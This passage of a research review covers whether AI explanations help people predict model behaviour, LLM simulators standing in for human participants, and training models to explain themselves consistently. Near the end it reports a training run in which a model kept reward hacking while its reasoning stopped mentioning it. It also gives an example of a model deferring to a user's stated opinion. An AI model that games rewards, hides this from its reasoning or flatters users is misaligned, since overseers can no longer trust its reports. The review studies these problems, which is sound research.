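The experiment also had no group that saw the second model's prediction without an explanation, so the disagreement alone may have made people more cautious. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found a similar effect in three preregistered experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion, they accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. Letting people decide when to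 ask another person for an opinion sometimes reduced overreliance without making them reject more right answers.

### Does disagreement show which advice is wrong?

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from several AI models that don't always agree. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made an initial prediction, read a prediction and written explanation from each of one, three or five models, and then predicted again. Each model was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but the models made different mistakes.

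The table shows what people did when they had three models and their own first answer differed from the majority's. "One dissent" means two models agreed and the third did not.

| Task | Wrong first answer corrected: models unanimous | Wrong first answer corrected: one dissent | Right first answer kept: models unanimous | Right first answer kept: one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
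| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one model disagreed with the others, people were much more likely to keep their first answer, which hurt them unless that answer was right. Part of the difference may be due to how hard the cases were, because the researchers did not choose when the models would disagree, and models probably disagree more on hard cases.

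Advice from five models made people more accurate when the models split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. But a near-even split gives little information about the right answer, so even someone who understood it perfectly might have gained nothing.

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the advice is less likely to be right when sources disagree. Mishra and colleagues removed this connection in an experiment with 240 people, who judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI assessed each car from photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the separate assessments, and half saw explanations.

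When the separate assessments disagreed, participants who could see this made much the same decisions as those who saw only the combined verdict. But when the assessments agreed, participants who could see this followed the AI more. Across all cases, showing the separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

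In that experiment, disagreement between explanations was not a sign of error, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. They were wrong to find agreement reassuring, although they had no way to know this. Agreement can also mislead people outside the laboratory, because a model that repeats a mistake consistently gives them no reason to doubt it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers most often when the explanations were consistent.

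### Stricter standards for models than for people

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, interviewed 20 experts who both teach and do research on learning. Five of the interviews were pilots. The experts rated how important it was for an AI's explanations of students' behaviour to be consistent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 when they imagined tutoring one student, 4.53 for teaching a class of 30, and 4.8 for running a school. Across the three settings, they rated consistency only about 0.1 points higher than other qualities, such as whether an explanation was easy to understand or act on.

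Swamy then asked 15 of the experts to imagine teaching a course too large for them to know every student. They considered disagreements between two human teaching assistants, and between two AI models with the same design and the same accuracy of 96.65%. The assistants and the models had the same information about three students:

- For one student, both sources predicted that the student was struggling, but for slightly different reasons.
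- For another, they gave completely different reasons for their predictions.
- For the last, they disagreed about the prediction itself.

The experts trusted fewer of the models as the disagreements grew, and the number fell sharply when the reasons became completely different. Their trust in the human assistants stayed about the same. Some experts said disagreement between people was normal, and one expected a well-trained model to make coherent predictions. Six thought models lacked a complete picture of the student, although Swamy had told them the assistants and models had the same information.

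Three of the 15 could not imagine that two models with the same design would make the same prediction for different reasons. But this happens easily. Swamy trained five neural networks on the same data from an online course, changing only their random starting weights. All were about 98% accurate. Yet an explanation method scored the importance of the time students spent on videos in week 10 at 0.34 for one network and 0 for another. An expert who takes such a difference as a sign of a faulty model misunderstands how neural networks behave.

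The interviews are weak evidence about how much trust people lose in practice. Only 15 people took part, the students were imaginary, and the experts seem to have considered the human assistants first, which may have influenced their views of the models. Swamy asked the experts whom they would trust and which reasons they would act on, but did not test whether they understood the models or made better decisions.

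### Contradictions that nobody notices

A contradiction can warn people only if they notice it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the conflicting statements were in the same short paragraph, but people still accepted 69.7% of the answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. If everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, and everyone else accepted it as often as they did with a consistent explanation, then only about one in six noticed (1 − 69.7 ÷ 83.3 = 0.16). The true share may be higher, because some people may have noticed the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway.

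Kim and colleagues thought most people could spot these contradictions, since the responses were short and needed no special knowledge. They warn that a contradiction in a long or technical response may have little or no effect. In Si and colleagues' experiment on judging claims, people who correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation most often said they did so because it contradicted itself, but those who overlooked a contradiction could not have given that reason.

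People notice some contradictions only if they look for them. Forty-five of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked sources. But people opened a link in only about 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links may not account for the whole difference, because people who open them may also be more careful in other ways.

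Most users see only a small part of what a model writes, so they may never see the two statements that conflict:

| Where the contradiction is | What someone must do to notice it |
|---|---|
| Within one explanation | Read it closely |
| Between answers to the same question | Ask the question again |
| Between an explanation and a later answer | Ask a related question and remember the explanation |
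| Between explanations that different people receive | Compare their explanations |

People can react to a contradiction only if they see both explanations. Someone who asks GPT-4 only about finding a BLT in Casablanca won't see its conflicting answer about pork belly. If a bank's model refuses two nearly identical applicants for different reasons, neither will know unless they compare letters, though an auditor who reads both could notice. People who use several explanation methods on the same prediction are much more likely to see conflicts than ordinary users, and most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed work this way.

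People trying to predict a model often see the contradiction too late for it to warn them. Someone who has read the sparrow explanation has no reason to doubt that the model will answer that penguins can fly, and learns otherwise only after making the wrong prediction. But in the experiments on conflicting advice, people could see the conflict before they made their final decision.

### Less trust is not a better mental model

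These studies measured whether people accepted advice, gave correct answers, understood what they had read, or trusted the AI. None tested whether people could predict a model's answers, and none tested the kind of inconsistency in the sparrow example, where an explanation conflicts with the model's answer to a related question.

Someone who notices the contradiction in Theta's answer about Brazil can reject it and give the right answer. They also learn that Theta makes mistakes, which may make them more cautious next time. But they still don't know whether Theta would make the same mistake about another continent, so they may be no better at predicting its answers.

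People may also misjudge what causes a contradiction. Some participants who saw Infomigo's conflicting passages thought that the AI had looked up incorrect information or become confused by conflicting sources. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different answers from the same information. These participants had a reason to be cautious, but their explanation could lead them to expect problems only on topics where sources disagree.

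Many people misunderstand what a model's explanation represents. In a think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants believed that ChatGPT's responses were at least roughly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Someone who believes this may take a contradiction as a sign that the model's reasoning was muddled, even if the explanation didn't reflect that reasoning.

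## Can language models replace people in these tests?

Researchers can use a language model to test cheaply whether an explanation contains information that helps predict another model, but such tests can't yet show whether people would use that information. Explanations have usually raised accuracy more for LLM simulators, the language models that take the place of human participants, than for people. Some simulators' predictions hardly change when they are given an explanation.

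### Cost, scale and what the swap assumes

Tests on people are slow and expensive. Chen, Zhong and colleagues needed 30 judgements from crowdworkers for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them. Mayne and colleagues used language models instead of people and collected about 406,000 predictions without explanations and the same number with them.

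Some researchers train a simulator to replace people in these tests. Sun trains one to predict the outputs of a model with the same design, once with explanations in the input and once without, and scores the explanations by the difference in accuracy. To justify this, Sun cites earlier findings that such scores correlate with people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. The justification is weak if those evaluations were ratings, because people's ratings have been a poor guide to what helps them predict a model's outputs.

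In most recent studies, researchers instead give a general-purpose language model written instructions, much as they would a human participant. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used this approach for ALMANACS, a fully automated test of explanation methods that covers twelve safety-related topics, such as ethical reasoning.

Whether a language model can replace people depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to estimate uplift for people, the simulator must be about as accurate as people both with and without explanations. Suppose people predict 60% of a model's answers without an explanation and 62% with one. A simulator that gets 45% without the explanation and 62% with it will show an uplift of 17 points instead of 2, even though it matches people's accuracy when the explanation is given. If researchers only want to rank explanations, a simulator that exaggerates every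 uplift is still useful, as long as the explanations that help it most are also the ones that help people most.

### Agreement with human annotators

The best evidence for the swap comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues. They checked how often a language model and a crowdworker drew the same conclusion from an explanation, and compared this with how often two crowdworkers did. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people who answer at random will sometimes agree:

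kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each answer yes half the time, they will agree on 50% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| More helpful reply | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

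GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-3 did not, and on the second task it was barely better than chance, so GPT-4's result may not hold for other models.

Agreement between people was itself low. On the yes-or-no questions, a crowdworker could conclude that the model would answer yes, would answer no, or that the explanation didn't settle the question. If people chose these three options equally often, a kappa of 0.504 would mean that two people agreed on about 67% of questions, and a kappa of 0.265 would mean about 51%.

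Chen, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people only for the task on which people agreed least. They reasoned that GPT-4's judgements were less noisy than people's, since it agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other. Less noise can have this effect. If everyone gives the most common reading of an explanation 80% of the time on two-option questions, two people will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulator that always gives the most common reading will agree with each person on 80%. But the difference in kappa was only 0.03. Low agreement may also reflect real differences in how people read the explanations, in which case no single simulator can represent them.

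The crowdworkers had instructions to rely on the explanation, so GPT-4 matched people doing a logic exercise. It might not match readers who doubt or forget an explanation. Everyone also saw the explanations, so the comparison can't show whether explanations help GPT-4 and people equally.

### Larger gains for simulators than for people

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measured how much explanations helped language models and people predict a model's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4.1 each predicted the answers of three models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average when they were chains of thought and by 32 when they were written after the answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 15 and 16 points, respectively. People's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

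Part of this gap comes from a difference in scoring. People had to choose yes or no even if they had no idea. The simulators could answer that they couldn't tell, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. An explanation could therefore raise a simulator's score just by making it guess more often. The table shows GPT-4.1's predictions of GPT-4's answers with chain-of-thought explanations, averaged over the seven types of follow-up question:

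| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which GPT-4.1 made a guess | 64% | 81% |
| Correct predictions, out of all questions | 54% | 70% |
| Correct predictions, out of those guessed | 84% | 86% |

With explanations, GPT-4.1 guessed much more often, but its guesses were hardly more accurate. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, explanations would have raised its accuracy from about 72% to 79%. This 7-point gain is less than half the reported gain, and only just at the upper end of the range consistent with the human results. It is probably a fairer comparison, though nobody knows how accurate GPT-4.1 would have been if forced to guess.

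The simulators may resemble people more than the headline figures suggest. Explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. They also made GPT-4.1 guess more often, but its guesses were hardly more accurate.

The simulators often made different predictions from people. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people on 60.1% of questions without explanations and 59.1% with them. On yes-or-no questions, where chance agreement is around 50%, this is a kappa of only about 0.2. The more capable GPT-4.1 matched people less often, on about 57% of questions both with and without explanations.

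If a simulator answers 84% of questions correctly and people answer 61% correctly, they would agree on about 57% even if their mistakes were unrelated. So there is little sign that simulators and people get the same questions wrong. Explanations sometimes reduced agreement. When the follow-up question added context, GPT-4.1 matched people on 66% of questions without explanations but only 48% with them.

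### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator may also predict a model well without learning anything from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tested this with classifiers that sorted biographies by occupation, news by topic, film reviews by verdict and short texts by emotion. Four language models were the simulators. In some conditions they first saw 20 practice texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them overall.

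In the condition with the least information, the simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, but they still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs correctly on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%, so these simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

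Adding practice examples and explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. Highlighted words, written reasons and descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts slightly helped three of the four simulators but made the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, worse.

One comparison suggests that the content of an explanation could matter little. Two methods explained a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the other gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. The simulator's average score was 71.2% with either method.

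The researchers suggest that simulators mostly classify the texts themselves because this is easier than working out what the classifier would do. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators had more trouble finding the answer without help. This evidence fits the researchers' suggestion but doesn't prove it, since the explanations may have contained little new information.

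Replacing the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" doesn't stop a simulator from relying on general knowledge if the explanations reveal what the labels mean. If an explanation links Class 0 to the word "surgeon", the simulator can work out which class that is and go back to classifying the texts itself. This is why an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every genuine method. Banning the class names from explanations would not solve the problem, because a word such as "operations" could reveal the same thing.

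The researchers make five recommendations:

- Include extra cases that the explained model gets wrong, since these show whether a simulator is predicting the model or the truth.
- Include an explanation that only names the class, to check whether the test rewards leakage.
- Use several simulators, prefer capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
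- Use new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they already know.

These steps would make automated tests more informative, but none of them compares a simulator with people. The simulators were also small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. More capable models may make better use of explanations.

People take the same shortcut, but they can't on subjects they know nothing about. So a well-informed simulator might gain little from an explanation that would help a novice a lot.

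### Gains with newer models

Mayne and colleagues found that simulators did better when given explanations, for all 18 of the newer models tested. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the follow-up case in each pair was another real profile from the same dataset. Earlier researchers had often asked a language model to write the follow-ups, which can produce irrelevant or medically impossible cases.

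This design avoids some of the problems with the classifiers. The simulators saw the explained model's original answer in both conditions, so the gain measures what the explanation added to it. They also could not look up whether a patient who seemed made up had heart disease. But the size of the gain depended on the simulator. The last two columns show how often each simulator predicted that the model would change its answer in cases where it did not.

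| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. The stronger ones each made about 20,000 pairs of predictions, compared with 122,000 for the others, so some of the difference may be due to which cases they saw. Even so, the simulators don't provide a single gain that researchers could expect to see in people, whose accuracy on these profiles without explanations is unknown.

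The simulators also seem to make different mistakes than people do. Without an explanation, the simulators often assumed that a small change in a profile would change the model's answer, and explanations helped partly by correcting this. The volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* often made the opposite assumption, that the model would repeat its first answer. Someone who always assumes this never wrongly predicts a change, so an explanation could help them only by showing when the answer does change.

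The results behind these averages vary widely by topic. Explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the simulators less accurate, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

Explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users also helped simulators more than their chains of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that the important points may be harder to find in a long text. If so, people might have even more trouble than language models, since they are more likely to skim.

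The five simulators mostly agreed about which models had the most helpful explanations. Agreement between their rankings was 0.75, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of one simulator, but language models may share tendencies that people don't have.

In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure tests whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour, but no people made predictions in the experiments they report. The results show that the explanations contain usable information, which is necessary but not sufficient for helping people.

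### Highlighted sentences and written reasons

Researchers can also use simulators to compare kinds of explanation that nobody has yet compared on people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, did this with 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered the questions or said the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini received the passage, one question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's exact answer to the other question.

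The researchers turned feature attributions into sentences so the simulator could read them in the same form as self-explanations. In one template, for example, they wrote that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence in the passage, and quoted that sentence. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
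| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words gave the simulator almost no useful information, which is consistent with the human experiments, where highlighting words in reviews rarely helped. Rewriting an attribution in more fluent language didn't make it more useful to the simulator, though human readers might well have preferred the more fluent version.

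The large advantage for chains of thought is more surprising, because Chen, Zhong and colleagues and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* both found no clear difference between them and post-hoc explanations. The passages may explain the advantage. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but according to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The chain of thought had given it information about the passage that would help it predict any careful reader's response.

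In a further test that supports this, Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on the explanation coming from the model being predicted. People might benefit from such hints too, or they might notice the missing office without them.

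The researchers repeated part of the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, and chains of thought again ranked first, followed by influential sentences. They also tried replacing people with a small "student" model trained on the explained model's answers and explanations. Only chains of thought consistently improved the student's predictions, whereas influential sentences had also helped the prompted simulators a lot. The two automated methods therefore gave conflicting results on whether influential sentences help. The researchers leave open how closely either method's results match human thinking, and only a test on people could show which method is the better guide to what helps them.

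## Can models be trained to explain themselves consistently, and does that help people?

Researchers can train models to give explanations that are more consistent with their other answers, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people predict what a model will do. In the main studies so far, either language models made the predictions or people only rated how good the explanations were.

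### Answers written to fit the explanation

Chen, Singh and colleagues call their method explanation-consistency finetuning. Finetuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". It writes related questions that the explanation should settle, such as "Can penguins fly?"
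2. Another language model, Claude 2, answers the related questions. It sees the original question and explanation, with instructions to keep its new explanations consistent with them. In the paper's example, the new explanation is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".
3. The researchers finetune a third model, Llama 2 13B, on the related questions and these answers and explanations.

They measured consistency as simulation precision, with a language model in place of the user. They finetuned a model on one general and three medical datasets, then tested it on those four and seven others.

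| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, four training datasets | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Consistency, seven unseen datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Consistency on reworded questions, seven unseen datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, seven unseen datasets | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The improvement carried over to new subjects, but it was small. On the unseen datasets, about three more answers in every 100 matched what the explanation implied. The researchers report that consistency rose on every dataset and for both types of question, but in their table it fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on reworded questions from one dataset. A difference that small could be due to chance.

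Some of the gain probably came from imitating stronger models. When Llama 2 did every step itself on one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%. Consistency rose by about 10% when GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote the training data. A company that trains the most capable model available has no stronger one to imitate, so the weaker result may be more relevant.

Training raised consistency by about 6% for explanations of correct answers but only about 1% for explanations of wrong ones, so inconsistency became a slightly better sign that an answer was wrong. The researchers suggest using it as one, which might help people decide when to rely on a model even if it didn't help them predict its answers. But the correlation between consistency and accuracy was still only 0.19 after training, and a user would have to ask several related questions to check an explanation's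 consistency.

### Added facts and simpler models

A model may contradict itself because it lacks a fact. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by adding facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to the model's input. They looked up things the input mentioned and chose one fact about each.

In one case, the input described a man on a dirt bike. A model called WT5 accepted the statement "A man is on a motorbike", with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. It rejected "The man is riding a motorbike", with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. Once the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model accepted both statements and gave the same explanation for each.

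Jang and colleagues searched for contradictions with a faster version of the method by Camburu and colleagues. It took 40 minutes instead of ten days on one dataset and found contradictions for 12.9% of WT5's test cases instead of 2.2%. They also had crowdworkers rate how well each explanation justified its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Rating | Cases with a contradiction | After adding facts |
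|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? NILE | 0.80 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Does one statement follow from another? WT5 | 0.76 | 12.9% | 11.5% |
| Commonsense questions, CAGE | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| Commonsense questions, WT5 | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |

Contradictions became less common in every row, and ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models avoided 58% of their earlier contradictions, but about a fifth of the contradictions they now made were new.

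The better-rated explanations were not always more consistent. On the commonsense questions, crowdworkers preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's, although the search found contradictions for WT5 more than twice as often. The search found only 13 contradictory explanations for WT5 on that task, so this comparison is based on very few cases. On the other task, the better-rated model was also more consistent. The crowdworkers did not predict any answers, so their ratings can't show whether fewer contradictions made the models easier to understand.

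Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, worked on a different kind of inconsistency, in which feature attribution methods disagree about the same decision. They left the methods alone and trained the model so that the methods would agree about it. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a second term to it:

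loss = (1 − λ) × error on the task + λ × disagreement between two attribution methods

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much agreement matters compared with accuracy. One method measures the gradient at the input being explained, and the other averages it along a path leading to that input. The two agree if the model responds to each feature in the same way all along the path, so the extra term pushes the model towards simpler behaviour.

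With λ at 0.5, the two methods' agreement on the order of features rose from 87% to 96% on housing data. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the researchers had not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Increasing agreement reduced accuracy, by less than two percentage points in one example, but the models stayed more accurate than linear ones.

Explanation methods could also agree more because they had stopped giving useful information. To check this, the researchers added random features to the data. On one dataset, LIME ranked a random feature among the top five in 11.8% of explanations of an ordinary model and 9.1% of explanations of a model trained for agreement. So the explanations don't seem to have got worse on this measure.

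Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not by itself make a model easier to interpret, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements about models trained this way. If people did, it might be because the models are simpler, not because their explanations agree. In the apartment experiments, people predicted the outputs of a model with two features much better than those of a model with eight.

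### Explanations rewritten to fit the behaviour

Explanation-consistency finetuning takes an explanation as given and trains the model on answers that fit it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mostly did the reverse. They took the model's answers as given and trained it to write reasoning that fitted them. One version of the method used hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B":

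1. The model answers a question with a hint, writing a chain of thought first, and answers the same question without the hint.
2. An LLM simulator reads the first question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the model answered without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state whether the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
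4. The researchers train the model towards the chains of thought that worked and away from those that didn't, then repeat the process.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. The model answered no with this hint and yes without it. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer by treating the act as a minor matter. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but readers could see this from its reasoning. It wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that the answer would normally be yes, and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

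Hase and Potts scored the simulator with a formula that rewards it both for detecting a hint's influence and for not reporting an influence that wasn't there:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

The score rose by 35 points in the main result and by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one dataset, the simulator detected 12% of the hints' influence before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions alone helped much less, even when they described exactly how the test worked. Length matters if people are going to read the reasoning, and the rewritten reasoning was no longer than before, averaging about 133 words.

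The method helped much less with ordinary related questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and not always because of the reasoning. To measure the uplift from the reasoning, Hase and Potts also tested a simulator that saw the model's first answer but not its reasoning. Uplift rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one dataset and from 1.5 to 3 points on another. On two others, predictions improved because the model's answers had changed, and the reasoning added no more than before. On a fifth dataset, which tests general knowledge, predictions did not improve.

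The gap between 35 points and 2 is unsurprising, because one sentence can report a hint, which is a single, visible influence, while an answer to an ordinary question may depend on more facts than a short explanation can list. Even among hints, the training helped mainly with those in favour of an answer, where it raised the score from 34% to 72%. For hints against an answer, such as a comment that marked an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

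### Trained explanations that misled strong simulators

The hints in that experiment were artificial. *Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, instead collected surprising behaviour from models' responses to real users' requests. Claude Opus 4.6 then edited each request in several ways and had the model respond again, to find out which edits made the behaviour disappear. This is how the researchers learned that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma 3 about the range of some random numbers.

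They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. Each model was trained on more than 20,000 reports that listed the likely causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported them. The larger model ran the investigations for its own reports, so it had no stronger model to imitate.

One test used questions with a hint that had not appeared in the models' training. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer and checked whether the explanation attributed the answer to the hint. A good explanation would do so only when removing the hint changed the answer.

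| Model and type of hint | Blamed a hint that mattered: before → after training | Blamed a hint that didn't matter: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

The smaller model learned to cite hints as the reason for its answers, but not to distinguish answers that a hint had changed from answers that it had not. Anyone who read only its explanations of the changed answers would think the training had worked very well. The larger model learned to make this distinction to some extent, and the share of its explanations that were right rose from 59% to 68%.

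In a second test, five simulators predicted whether a particular edit to a request would change a model's behaviour, both from the conversation alone and with the model's explanation added. Explanations from the untrained models did not make the predictions more accurate. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

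The researchers point out that strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation, so an explanation would have to be very good to improve their predictions. Any plausible guess about the cause may help a weak simulator. A trained explanation could similarly help novices and mislead experts, but the results can't show whether people resemble the weak or the strong simulators.

Both models improved when the researchers trained them to answer yes-or-no questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?", becoming about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. So the training seems to have taught Qwen3-8B general facts about its behaviour, and there was no sign that it could use knowledge of itself that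 an outsider lacked.

### How consistency can rise without better understanding

Explanations can become more consistent by becoming vaguer or narrower. Suppose training replaces "all birds can fly" with "songbirds can fly". In the earlier example, the first explanation settled seven follow-up questions and matched the model's answers on five, a precision of 71%. The second settles only the question about robins and matches the model's answer, so its precision is 100%. But a reader who has to guess the other six answers will get about three right, for a total of four correct predictions instead of five. An explanation so vague that it settles no questions has no precision score, so it doesn't lower the average.

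Chen, Singh and colleagues found no correlation between an explanation's length and its score. Training could still have made explanations vaguer, because a vague explanation can be as long as a specific one. In one example, though, they report that training made an explanation more precise. The original claimed that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. Reporting simulation generality alongside precision would show which effect was more common.

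Consistency can also rise because a model changes its answers to fit a false explanation, as in the training example about penguins. A model that learned from it would answer that penguins and ostriches can fly, so all seven of its answers would match "all birds can fly". Its precision would rise from 71% to 100%, while its accuracy would fall from 100% to 71%. Someone who believed the explanation would predict the model perfectly but be wrong about birds. The model would become harder to predict for anyone who knew that penguins can't fly and expected it to answer correctly.

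This does not seem to have happened on a large scale, since Llama 2's average accuracy rose. Its accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of the seven unseen datasets, but each drop is small enough to be due to chance. Answers can also improve. In another example, the model correctly explained that one Marvel film came out in 2014 and another in 2015. Training hardly changed this explanation, but its consistency rose from 6% to 95% because the model's answers to related questions now agreed with the dates.

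Finally, training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

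In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning it. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model and was not meant to make explanations consistent. But it shows that training can stop a model's reasoning from reflecting its behaviour. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was hacking less. A score that only compares explanations with each other could also improve without the explanations matching the model's behaviour any better. Simulation precision could detect the problem, but only if the follow-up questions gave the model an opportunity to hack.

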